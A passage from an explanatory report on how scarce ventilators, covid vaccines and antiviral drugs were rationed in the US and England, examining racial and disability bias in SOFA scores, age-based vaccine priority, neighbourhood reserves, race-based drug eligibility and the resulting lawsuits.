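| 6 to 7 | 11.1% | 9.4% |
| 8 | 16.6% | 15.5% |
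| 9 to 11 | 23.8% | 26.2% |
| 12 or more | 50.1% | 47.7% |

The kidney points accounted for much of the error. Black patients were less likely to die than White patients with the same kidney points, probably in part because Black patients have higher creatinine on average, a difference that once led doctors to put a race term in the eGFR. The points for blood clotting had a slight error in the opposite direction.

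Miller and colleagues then had to raise the SOFA cut-off for Black patients by two points before those who qualified for a ventilator were as likely to die as the White patients who did. They concluded that in a severe shortage, under rules that treat only patients with a SOFA score below 6, the score would wrongly exclude 15.6% of Black patients.

That figure is probably much too high. It equalises the average risk of everyone selected, which depends on how many patients are far from the cut-off, the problem of infra-marginality again. The Black patients it adds have scores of 6 or 7, and 9.4% of them died, far more than the 3.8% of White patients who qualified. Comparing patients near the cut-off suggests that a Black patient was about as likely to die as a White patient with a SOFA about half a point lower. The error is real, but correcting it would move far fewer people. (These are raw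 rates, and the racial difference in the top tier was somewhat larger after adjustment for hospital.)

Age may explain part of the difference, because the Black patients were nearly eight years younger on average and SOFA ignores age. *Age and Saving Lives in Crisis Standards of Care* (2025) examined 7,660 severely ill patients at 22 hospitals and found that each extra decade of age raised the risk of death by the same amount as 2.6 SOFA points. Adding age to the score improved its predictions and narrowed, but didn't remove, the calibration differences between racial groups. Miller and colleagues also found that a difference remained after they adjusted for age, other illnesses and diagnosis.

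### Do the rules rank Black patients lower?

The Boston hospitals had complete scores for 498 patients, of whom 79 were Black. The score put 15.2% of Black patients in the lowest priority group, compared with 8.1% of other patients. Neither the SOFA points nor the long-term points differed significantly between Black patients and others. The gap in priority would no longer have been statistically significant if 11 Black patients had been in the lowest group instead of 12.

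Gershengorn and colleagues found no racial gap among 1,127 patients in Miami. Based on each patient's worst score, 7.7% of both Black and White patients fell into the lowest priority group. Adding the long-term points to SOFA lowered the priority of 16% of both Black and White patients. In New York, Walsh and colleagues simulated 15 days of shortage among 674 patients on ventilators. Black patients were 12.2% of the total and 11.6% of those who lost or never got a ventilator, but the hospitals had not recorded race for a third of the patients.

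These results conflict less than they seem to, because the researchers asked different questions. Ashana's and Miller's teams tested calibration, meaning whether patients with the same score survived equally often in each group. The other three teams compared the priority each group received. A rule can rank two groups equally and still be unfair to the one whose members survive more often at each score. Gershengorn and colleagues didn't check for this. The Boston score was about equally accurate for Black and White patients, and the gap between them arose because Black patients were sicker.

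The mix of patients also matters. In Boston, 72% of Black patients and 32% of White patients had covid, and the racial gap disappeared when Riviello and colleagues analyzed patients with and without covid separately. The Miami data included people on ordinary covid wards. Seven in ten patients there never left the top priority group, which limits how much priority could differ between racial groups.

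The size of any gap depends on the cut-offs. Miller and colleagues' estimate for a severe shortage falls from 15.6% to 9.0% if the top tier includes everyone with a SOFA below 8, as in New York's rule, and to 6.5% if it includes everyone below 9, as in Maryland's. SOFA also puts a hospital's Black patients at a greater disadvantage if many of them have kidney disease. In Miller and colleagues' data, 20% of Black patients and 12% of White patients had it. When Ashana and colleagues removed creatinine from SOFA, the racial miscalibration shrank.

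A patient's priority for a ventilator can depend heavily on which triage rule is used. *Comparison of 2 Triage Scoring Guidelines for Allocation of Mechanical Ventilators* (2020) applied two rules to 40,439 admissions. One rule gave the lowest priority to 4.3% of them and the other to 8.9%, and the two groups were mostly different people.

### The disability complaints

Disability groups objected before any hospital had run short of ventilators. Alabama's 2010 criteria allowed doctors to deny ventilators to people with "profound mental retardation" or "moderate to severe dementia", and seemed to allow age cut-offs. The Alabama Disabilities Advocacy Program and The Arc complained to the civil rights office of the federal health department (HHS). *OCR Reaches Early Case Resolution With Alabama* (HHS, 2020) reports that the state agreed on 8 April 2020 to withdraw the criteria and not to write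 similar ones. The office closed the case without finding the state liable.

Pennsylvania settled 13 days after the civil rights complaint against it was filed, according to The Bradford Era's *Civil rights complaint against PA resolved* (2020). Tennessee settled in June and Utah in August, as HHS's *OCR Resolves Complaint with Utah After it Revised Crisis Standards of Care* (2020) reports. The HHS Office for Civil Rights (OCR) told states to stop excluding people by diagnosis, and not to consider long-term survival or the amount of care a patient would need.

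SOFA can also mislead doctors about disabled people. Its consciousness points depend on how well a patient speaks and moves, so someone who has never been able to speak can score as though their brain were failing. A fair assessment would compare such patients with their usual condition, just as it would compare Julia's creatinine with her usual level.

### The frailty scale in England

England had a similar dispute over a different tool. On 20 March 2020 the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the health service on treatment, told hospitals to rate every adult's frailty on admission. The scale runs from 1 (very fit) to 9 (close to death) and depends largely on how much help a person needs with daily life. Patients who scored below 5 would go to critical care if they needed it. For those who scored 5 or above, doctors were to discuss with specialists whether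 critical care was appropriate.

A young woman with cerebral palsy who needs help with washing and dressing could score 6 or 7 on the frailty scale without being any closer to death. Campaigners threatened to take NICE to court, and on 25 March it limited the scale to patients over 65, as *Frailty Triage* recounts. NICE also exempted people with stable long-term disabilities. The scale is relevant for older patients, since *The Importance of Taking a Patient-Centered, Community-Based Approach* reports that frail people with covid died sooner and stayed in hospital longer. Critics can still object that busy doctors may overlook the exemption and judge a 70-year-old who has always used a wheelchair by a crude score.

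### Should the years after discharge count?

The philosopher John Harris had set out the main objection in 1987, in an attack on quality-adjusted life-years. He argued that using them to allocate care puts disabled and chronically ill people in double jeopardy, because they have already had the bad luck of their condition and then have less chance of being saved as a result. He also held that a person who wants to go on living loses everything by dying, whether they have one year left or forty.

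The American plans didn't adjust for quality of life, but the argument applies to length of life too, because many disabling illnesses shorten it. The argument also applies to poverty. Chronic illness is more common among Black, Hispanic and Native American people, partly because of poverty and poor care, so points for long-term illness can lower their chance of getting a ventilator. In Miller and colleagues' data, Pennsylvania's rule lowered the priority of 9.6% of Black patients for chronic illness, compared with 6.8% of White patients.

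Defenders of counting years reply that somebody will get the ventilator, and that the person who goes without it also loses the rest of their life. Suppose two patients each have a 60% chance of leaving hospital alive, after which one would live 20 years and the other one year. Treating the first saves 12 years on average, treating the second saves 0.6, and tossing a coin to choose between them saves 6.3. In this example, tossing a coin saves as many lives on average as treating the first patient, but fewer years. Ignoring illness when allocating ventilators would save fewer lives as well, because heart failure and advanced cancer also make patients less likely to survive the infection.

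The objection is therefore strongest against points for years far in the future, and weakest against points for illnesses that affect survival in hospital. *PREparedness, REsponse and SySTemic transformation (PRE-RE-SyST)* applies this distinction to Down's syndrome, which shouldn't count by itself, although a heart problem that often comes with it may. A practical reason for the same distinction is that a triage officer can't reliably guess whether a stranger will be alive in five years. The public seems to lean this way too. In surveys that Gershengorn and colleagues cite, doctors favoured counting both short-term and long-term survival, while the public preferred to save the most lives. Black respondents were less keen than White ones on saving the most life-years and more likely to favour first come, first served.

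### What the remedies would do

Massachusetts tried to remove the bias from its long-term points. Its first plan, of 7 April 2020, counted chronic conditions. After protests from doctors and members of Congress, the state switched on 20 April to a doctor's estimate of whether the patient would live one year or five. There is no sign in the Boston data that this helped. Under the first version, 8.6% of Black patients and 8.2% of others got the maximum long-term points. Under the second, the figures were 20.4% and 15.2%. The numbers are too small to show that the change made things worse, but a doctor's estimate of life expectancy still reflects chronic illness.

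Either dropping the long-term points or removing creatinine from SOFA would lower Julia's priority score from 5 to 3. A milder option is to cap the kidney points for people with long-standing kidney disease. With a cap of two, Julia's SOFA would be 7 and her priority score 4. A cap keeps some information about kidney function, which helps predict death, but patients with sudden kidney failure need the full points.

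A lottery ignores chronic illness and every other difference between patients. Riviello and colleagues simulated a lottery for the 244 Boston patients who had been on ventilators, assuming that anyone denied a ventilator would die.

| | Severe shortage | Mild shortage |
|---|---|---|
| Patients denied a ventilator | 140 | 30 |
| Extra deaths under the score | 76 | 8 |
| Extra deaths under a lottery | 88 | 23 |
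| Black patients who would die because of the score | 43.9% | 4.9% |
| Other patients who would die because of the score | 28.6% | 3.0% |

The lottery led to 12 more deaths than the score in the severe shortage, a difference that just missed statistical significance, and 15 more in the mild one. The lottery's two results are not quite consistent. Under a random draw, would-be survivors should make up the same share of the patients denied ventilators in both shortages, but they made up 63% (88 of 140) in the severe one and 77% (23 of 30) in the mild one. At 63%, the lottery would cause about 19 deaths in the mild shortage, still more than twice as many as the score. No racial group consistently did better under the lottery, so it would have caused more deaths without clearly helping the people it was meant to protect.

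Another proposal would subtract points from patients who live in deprived neighbourhoods, using the kind of index that officials later used for vaccines. If Julia lived in one, a one-point correction would lower her score from 5 to 4. The correction wouldn't name race, which makes it easier to defend in American courts, and it would reach poor patients of every race. But in the Boston data, patients from the most vulnerable quarter of neighbourhoods had about the same scores and death rates as everyone else, so a correction would have put them ahead of equally ill patients rather than undone a bias in the score. The better argument for it is that their neighbourhoods were hit harder by covid, since 62% of these patients had it, compared with 39% of the others. Neither the Boston nor the New York simulation tested a deprivation correction, so we can't tell from them how many more patients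 would die under one.

The loss from a reserve is more predictable. If a hospital with ten ventilators sets aside two for patients from deprived areas and ranks everyone by score within each pool, at most two ventilators go to patients who would not have received one under a single ranking.

Some changes to triage rules would save lives without widening racial disparities. New York's guideline treated slow recovery as failure, a flaw unrelated to race. In Walsh and colleagues' simulation of the guideline, 164 patients lost or never got a ventilator, though 44% of them had survived on one in reality. Only 35% of the patients who received the reallocated ventilators survived. Nearly half of those who lost out had been on a ventilator for at least a week with a moderate SOFA score, or with a low one that wasn't improving, and 61% of this group lived. Walsh and colleagues then changed the rule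 so that doctors would rank the lowest-priority patients by their current SOFA score instead of drawing lots. This increased the number of patients denied ventilators to 188 but reduced the number of survivors among them from 73 to about 47, and racial disparities did not get worse.

### What later plans kept

In February 2022 the federal civil rights office advised against considering "likelihood of survival long after hospital discharge", because it is hard to predict and has little to do with whether a ventilator will work. *Triage Procedures for Critical Care Resource Allocation During Scarcity* (Ennis, Riggan and colleagues, 2023) examined the 32 state plans that were public in June 2023 and gave step-by-step instructions. Twenty-one still used expected survival after discharge, most often over one year. New Jersey and Pennsylvania used five-year survival, and Montana and Oklahoma used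 ten-year survival for cancer patients.

Twenty plans listed chronic conditions, and eleven of these excluded patients who had them, though in five states the list covered only people who were about to die anyway. The severity thresholds varied widely. Oklahoma lowered the priority of people with mild heart failure, while New Mexico did so only for those in the most severe class.

*Evaluation of SOFA-2 Score Performance Across Demographic Subgroups* (2026) tested the revised SOFA score and found similar calibration across the recorded racial groups. The new score slightly overestimated deaths among men and underestimated them among women, so a triage rule based on it would give some men too low a priority. It also badly underestimated deaths among the 14% of patients with no recorded race.

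Minnesota has dropped a clause that lowered the priority of people with a poor long-term outlook or a continuing need for treatment such as dialysis. Alaska, Arkansas and Michigan had copied the clause and still had it in their plans in 2023.

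## Vaccines and antiviral drugs in the covid-19 pandemic

Hospitals rarely used ventilator scores, but US officials rationed covid vaccines in the months after the first doses arrived in December 2020. Disadvantage often reduces the years a patient gains from a transplant, but it can increase the gain from a vaccine. Vaccines help people most when they are likely to catch the virus and die of it, and poverty, crowded housing and work outside the home all raise that risk.

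### Why oldest first left people out

The simplest way to prevent deaths is to vaccinate the oldest people first. In *Risk factor targeting for vaccine prioritization during the COVID-19 pandemic*, a model of California's epidemic, age was by far the strongest risk factor for death. Age is also easy to check, whereas a rule based on medical conditions can miss people who have no doctor to diagnose them. Vaccinating the oldest first also suits the aim of saving the most years of life, because the risk of dying from covid rises with age faster than the remaining years of life fall. Goldstein, Cassidy and Wachter argued in 2021 that it saves the most lives and the most years of life.

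A single age cut-off covers some groups much better than others. Among Americans who had died of covid by 22 July 2020, 10% of White people, 28% of Black people and 37% of Hispanic people were under 65, according to *Variation in racial/ethnic disparities in COVID-19 mortality by age*. Minority populations are younger on average, and their members faced a higher risk at each age.

*The Surge of Summer through Winter, 2020‒2021* (Hayes-Bautista, Hsu and Hernández, 2021) gives California's covid death rates per 100,000 people in January 2021. The table adds an assumed number of remaining years of life for each age band, the same for both groups. The last two columns show the years of life that 100,000 vaccinations would save if they prevented all of those deaths.

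| Age | Latino death rate | White death rate | Years left (assumed) | Years saved, Latino | Years saved, White |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 and over | 1,829 | 820 | 8 | 14,600 | 6,600 |
| 65–79 | 681 | 155 | 15 | 10,200 | 2,300 |
| 50–64 | 207 | 35 | 25 | 5,200 | 900 |
| 35–49 | 45 | 7 | 40 | 1,800 | 300 |

Vaccinating the oldest first saves the most lives and the most years of life among White people and among Latinos considered separately, but not when the two groups are considered together. An oldest-first rule vaccinates White people aged 65 to 79 before Latinos aged 50 to 64, although these Latinos are a third more likely to die of covid-19. Moving 100,000 doses from these White people to these Latinos would prevent about 53 more deaths and save about 2,900 more years of life. A dose also saves more years on average when given to a Latino aged 65 to 79 than to a White person over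 80.

The estimates of years of life saved are probably too high, since people who die of covid tend to be sicker than others their age. The order of the groups is more reliable, though it depends on risks staying roughly as they were.

Broad age bands can hide a reversal of this kind. *How race, sex and age interact in association with COVID-19 outcomes* (Nguemeni Tiako and Browne, 2023) reports that by June 2021, Black men aged 40 to 59 in Michigan had died at four times the rate of White men of that age (284 against 66 per 100,000). White men aged 60 and over had died at a higher rate still, 643 per 100,000. But that band includes both men of 61 and men of 90, so the figures can't show whether a Black man of 58 was in more danger than a White man of 66.

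### Essential workers or older people

The Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices, which advises the federal Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), debated during 2020 which groups to vaccinate first. It expected enough vaccine for about 20 million people in the first weeks. The groups it considered were 21 million health workers, 87 million other essential workers, more than 100 million adults with high-risk medical conditions and 53 million people aged 65 or over.

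Everyone agreed that health workers should be vaccinated first. In *The Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices’ Ethical Principles for Allocating Initial Supplies*, McClung, Chamberland and colleagues (2020) considered the effects of giving priority to other groups. Vaccinating older people would prevent deaths directly, but a strict age rule could widen disparities, partly because minority groups are underrepresented among people over 65. Essential workers couldn't stay at home, about a quarter of them lived in low-income families, and keeping them healthy would protect other people.

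The committee's evidence on workers was mostly about infections. In Utah, Hispanic and non-White workers made up 24% of the workforce in the affected industries but 73% of the cases in workplace outbreaks. Outbreaks at meat and poultry plants in 23 states had infected 16,233 workers. Among those whose race was recorded, 87% were from minority groups. Eighty-six of the infected workers had died, or about one in 190. Nobody was counting infections among essential workers nationally, so the committee couldn't compare their death rate with the known rates for older people, which were 719 per 100,000 for those aged 75 and over and 188 per 100,000 for those aged 65 to 74.

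*The Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices’ Updated Interim Recommendation for Allocation* (Dooling, Marin and colleagues, 2020) explains the compromise the committee reached on 20 December. After health workers and care-home residents, the next phase would cover 19 million people aged 75 or over and 30 million "frontline" workers, such as police officers, teachers, grocery staff and farm workers. People aged 65 to 74 would wait for the phase after that.

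Three-fifths of the people in that phase were workers, most of them at low risk of dying from covid-19. The compromise could prevent as many deaths as an age rule only if vaccinating workers prevented many infections among the people around them. There was some reason to expect this, since 18% of Hispanic Americans over 75 lived in a multigenerational household, compared with 4% of White Americans over 75.

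The advice didn't bind the states, and many departed from it, as *Public Perspectives on COVID-19 Vaccine Prioritization* notes. In January 2021 many states opened vaccination to everyone over 65. The federal government sent doses to states in proportion to their populations, even when infections were surging in only some of them. The health secretary called this fair. *Errors in Converting Principles to Protocols* disagrees, and criticises the committee for not addressing location at all in its advice.

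### Adding neighbourhood to age

Wrigley-Field, Kiang and colleagues (2021), in *Geographically targeted COVID-19 vaccination is more equitable and averts more deaths*, tested what targeting vaccines by place could have added. They used 2020 death certificates from California and Minnesota, excluding care-home residents and, where they could, health workers, who already had priority. That left 24,880 deaths in California and 2,584 in Minnesota. The table gives the share of each group's deaths that occurred at 75 or over, which an age cut-off of 75 could have prevented.

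| | California | Minnesota |
|---|---|---|
| White | 65% | 65% |
| Black | 40% | 33% |
| Latino | 35% | 27% |
| Asian | 61% | 32% |
| Deprived areas of big cities | 35% | 40% |

They then measured how well several rules picked out people at high risk. They used the 2020 death rate among the people each rule made eligible to estimate the deaths that 100,000 doses would avert. Their deprivation index covered education, jobs, housing and poverty, but not race. The neighbourhood rule added a younger age group from a deprived area if its death rate was higher than that of the youngest age group eligible statewide. This lowered the age cut-off from 70 to 60 in deprived parts of big cities.

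| Eligible group | Deaths averted per 100,000 doses, California | Minnesota |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone aged 60 to 74 | 145 | 95 |
| Everyone aged 70 to 74 | 210 | 168 |
| Everyone aged 70 to 74, and people from 60 in high-risk areas | 222 | 179 |

Wrigley-Field and colleagues emphasise the gap between the first and last rows, which is 53% in California and 88% in Minnesota. Some states lowered the age limit for everyone, in part to reach minority groups, and the comparison shows that this was a poor way to reach them. But the neighbourhood rule averts only about 6% more deaths than a plain cut-off at 70 in either state. Few people live in the added areas, so the gain is small, and including them takes few doses from anyone else.

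The effect on racial shares was modest too. In Minnesota, minority groups made up 11% of those eligible under the neighbourhood rule and 8% under the lower limit for everyone. In California the share barely changed. In Minnesota, extending eligibility to whole racial groups by the same test would have identified people at high risk better than using neighbourhood did. In California it would have done so only if the rule had singled out Latinos, the group at highest risk.

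The more equal rule saved more lives partly because of how it was designed. A younger group could join only if its members were more likely to die than people already eligible, so every addition raised the average risk among eligible people. The more informative finding is that such groups existed. This required disadvantaged people to be younger than others and also at much higher risk at each age, as they were in both states. The result also assumes that the added people accept the vaccine as readily as everyone else and that it protects them equally well.

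A looser rule could avert fewer deaths. Wrigley-Field and colleagues also modelled vaccinating every adult in the small districts with the highest death rates, alongside people aged 65 to 69 across California. With 500 districts, the deaths averted per 100,000 doses fell from 158 to 145, because many doses went to healthy people in their twenties. The break-even point was about 220 districts. But if a local campaign also made older residents 50% more likely to get vaccinated, the 500 districts would avert 185 deaths per 100,000 doses. Whether the looser rule saves more lives therefore depends on whether it reaches older people who were already eligible but hadn't been vaccinated.

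The main results held when the researchers repeated the analysis using only deaths from November and December 2020. This addresses the possible objection that neighbourhoods hit hard in 2020 had more people with some immunity by 2021. The analysis left out infections that vaccination would have prevented in other people, which probably makes the neighbourhood rules look worse than they were.

Who gets vaccinated depends on more than who is eligible. About six weeks after Minnesota opened vaccination to people over 65, White residents were about 25% more likely than others to have had a dose. In Michigan, 37% of White men and 24% of Black men were fully vaccinated by June 2021. California's rules targeted postcodes, which are larger and more mixed than the districts in the study, so Wrigley-Field and colleagues doubt that the rules would bring the same benefits. They add that a clinic in a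 poor neighbourhood may still vaccinate people from elsewhere.

### Reserving part of the supply

Officials can prevent that by reserving some doses for residents. In a reserve system, they divide the supply into categories, each with its own order of priority. The economists Parag Pathak, Tayfun Sönmez, Utku Ünver and Bumin Yenmez developed this approach in 2020 for the pandemic. In *Minimalist Market Design* (2024), Sönmez argues that task forces in New York and Minnesota could have split their ventilators this way, instead of trying to fit another aim into the SOFA score.

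The order in which officials fill the categories can matter as much as their size. Suppose there are ten doses, four of them reserved for people from deprived areas, and officials rank everyone by risk. Those from deprived areas rank 1, 3, 6, 9, 12, 14 and 15.

| Method | Doses to deprived areas | Doses to others |
|---|---|---|
| No reserve | 4 | 6 |
| Reserved doses first, then open doses | 4 | 6 |
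| Open doses first, then reserved doses | 7 | 3 |

If officials give out the reserved doses first, these go to the people in places 1, 3, 6 and 9, who would all have got a dose anyway, so the reserve changes nothing. If they give out the six open doses first, the people in places 1, 3 and 6 get open doses. The four reserved doses then go to the next eligible people, down to place 15, and the people in places 7, 8 and 10 go without. A promise to reserve 40% of doses therefore means little unless officials also announce which doses they will give out first.

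Reserving doses for different groups can also waste doses when some people belong to more than one group. Suppose one dose is reserved for health workers and another for residents of a deprived area. Lena qualifies for both and Milo only as a health worker. If Lena takes the health worker's dose, Milo gets nothing, and the other dose may go to waste. If she takes the deprived-area dose, both get one. In *Efficient, Fair, and Incentive-Compatible Healthcare Rationing*, Aziz and Brandl (2021) look for rules that avoid such waste, respect each group's priorities and give nobody a reason to misreport which groups they belong to.

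### Race as a risk factor for scarce drugs

A new shortage began in late 2021, when regulators approved several covid treatments for high-risk patients but there were too few courses to treat them all. New York State told doctors to give higher-risk patients priority and to count "non-white race or Hispanic/Latino ethnicity" as a risk factor, following similar guidance from the CDC. A healthy Hispanic patient could therefore meet a requirement for a risk factor when a healthy White patient of the same age did not. Minnesota and Utah gave patients points for race or ethnicity when scoring them for scarce antibody treatments. Both states removed the points in January 2022 under political and legal pressure.

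New York justified the rule by citing "longstanding systemic health and social inequities". The argument was that race predicted risk, since minority patients had died at higher rates throughout the pandemic. This argument is stronger for vaccines than for treatments. A vaccine prevents infection as well as death, so a group's higher chance of catching the virus matters. A patient who needs treatment is already infected, so only the risk of dying once infected matters.

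In *Structural racism and COVID-19 response*, Holden, Simon and colleagues (2022) separated the risk of infection from the risk of death after infection for Illinois in 2020. They recalculated deaths as if Black and Hispanic residents had been infected only as often as White residents of the same age. This removed 79% of the excess deaths among Black residents and 87% among Hispanic residents. On those figures, race mainly predicted exposure, which is no longer relevant once someone has tested positive.

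The Michigan data point the other way. Among men aged 60 and over with a confirmed infection, 17.9% of Black men and 11.2% of White men died. Testing complicates both results, because a group that gets fewer tests has more mild cases missing from the records, which makes its death rate look higher. A real difference would justify points for race only if it remained after accounting for diabetes, obesity and the other conditions already on the list. A single category for everyone who isn't White would also be inaccurate, since Asian residents of Michigan had died at lower rates than White residents.

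A different defence of adding a point for race is that it might offset unequal access, since minority patients were less likely to receive covid drugs even when they qualified. But helping patients to find a prescriber and a pharmacy would address that problem more directly.

### The lawsuits

Opponents filed three suits against New York's policy in January and February 2022 (Affordable Care Act Litigation, *COVID Risk Factors*). They argued that the state could have pursued the same aim without considering race by requiring every patient to have a listed medical condition, according to Legal Insurrection (2023), a legal website that sided with the plaintiffs. By March the state was arguing that nobody was being turned away because the shortage had ended.

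The courts never ruled on the main question. Judges dismissed two of the suits because the plaintiffs lacked standing, meaning a concrete injury that a court could remedy, and the federal appeals court in New York agreed. According to the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank that backed the plaintiffs, that court wanted them to show another shortage and a doctor who had refused them treatment because of the guidance. This is hard to show because a shortage can end before any patient gets to court. The New York Attorney General's *Brief for Respondent James V. McDonald* (2023) defended the result, arguing that any injury depended on a chain of events that might never happen.

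On 30 June 2023, the Supreme Court declined to hear the case. In *Roberts v. McDonald*, Justice Alito (2023), joined by Justice Thomas, agreed with that decision because the shortage had passed. But he wrote that New York's general reference to inequities would not have justified denying anyone treatment, and that there would be "a very strong case for prompt review" if a government did this again.

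### A weighted lottery in Pittsburgh

In December 2021 the University of Pittsburgh Medical Center, a system of 35 hospitals, learned that it would receive 450 courses of an antibody drug that helps protect people whose immune systems respond poorly to vaccines. More than 200,000 of its patients might have qualified, and Pennsylvania's guidelines did not allow hospitals to consider race. *Weighted Lottery to Equitably Allocate Scarce Supply of COVID-19 Monoclonal Antibody* (McCreary, Essien and colleagues, 2023) describes how the center chose among these patients.

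A committee rejected first come, first served and referral by doctors, because both would have favoured patients who were already well connected. It limited the lottery to the 10,834 patients with the weakest immune systems and entered all of them automatically. It entered patients from the most deprived neighbourhoods twice, using the same kind of index as Wrigley-Field and colleagues. The hospitals also set up 22 injection centres and arranged transport for patients without a car.

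| | In the draw | Offered the drug | Received it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deprived neighbourhoods | 1,800 | 131 | 36 |
| Other neighbourhoods | 9,034 | 319 | 89 |
| Black patients | 767 | 41 | 3 |
| White patients | 9,822 | 402 | 118 |

The second entry worked as the committee intended. The lottery offered the drug to 131 people from deprived neighbourhoods, when it would have been about 75 without the weighting, and they accepted about as often as everyone else. The second entry did much less for Black patients. They received about nine extra offers, but only 7% of Black patients offered the drug received it, compared with 29% of White patients. At that rate, the nine extra offers led to less than one extra treatment.

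Black patients were more likely to be unreachable by telephone, to have covid already, or to be ineligible for another reason. Many patients of all backgrounds refused. The call came from a stranger rather than their own doctor, the drug had only emergency approval, and some worried about the fee for the injection.

The neighbourhood weight also had a limit that better telephone calls would not remove. Black patients were three times as likely as White patients to live in a deprived neighbourhood, but few of the hospitals' eligible patients were Black, so 79% of the patients who got a second entry were White.

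The amount of health lost by using a lottery is unknown, because McCreary and colleagues did not track patients' outcomes. The loss was probably small, since the draw included only people at high medical risk and lasted until supply caught up on 23 February 2022, by which time every patient in the group had received an offer.

### Race and place in US law in 2026

No US court appears to have ruled on whether a government may ration medicine by race. The New York cases ended without a decision, and Alito's statement is not binding. But a state that repeated New York's policy would probably lose in court. The Supreme Court's 2023 ruling against race-conscious university admissions allows governments to treat people differently by race in very few circumstances, chiefly to remedy specific, identified discrimination that broke the law. A rough link between race and risk does not qualify. Restoring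 kidney patients' waiting time comes closer to qualifying, because it depends on each patient's own test results.

Priority by place is easier to defend in court than priority by race. Courts usually uphold a rule that doesn't mention race if it has a reasonable purpose, unless challengers prove that officials adopted it in order to favour or harm a racial group. The choice of index therefore matters, because a widely used federal measure, the social vulnerability index, includes the racial composition of an area. Wrigley-Field and colleagues avoided it for that reason.

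The stated purpose matters too. In July 2025 the Justice Department warned organisations that receive federal money against targeting areas mainly because of their racial make-up. Pittsburgh's committee justified the second entry by saying that people in deprived neighbourhoods were more likely to catch covid and to belong to groups that had died at higher rates. The first reason would be easy to defend today, but the second reason could make the policy easier to challenge.

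An oldest-first rule carries little legal risk, however unequal its results, especially since the federal health department dropped its disparate-impact test.
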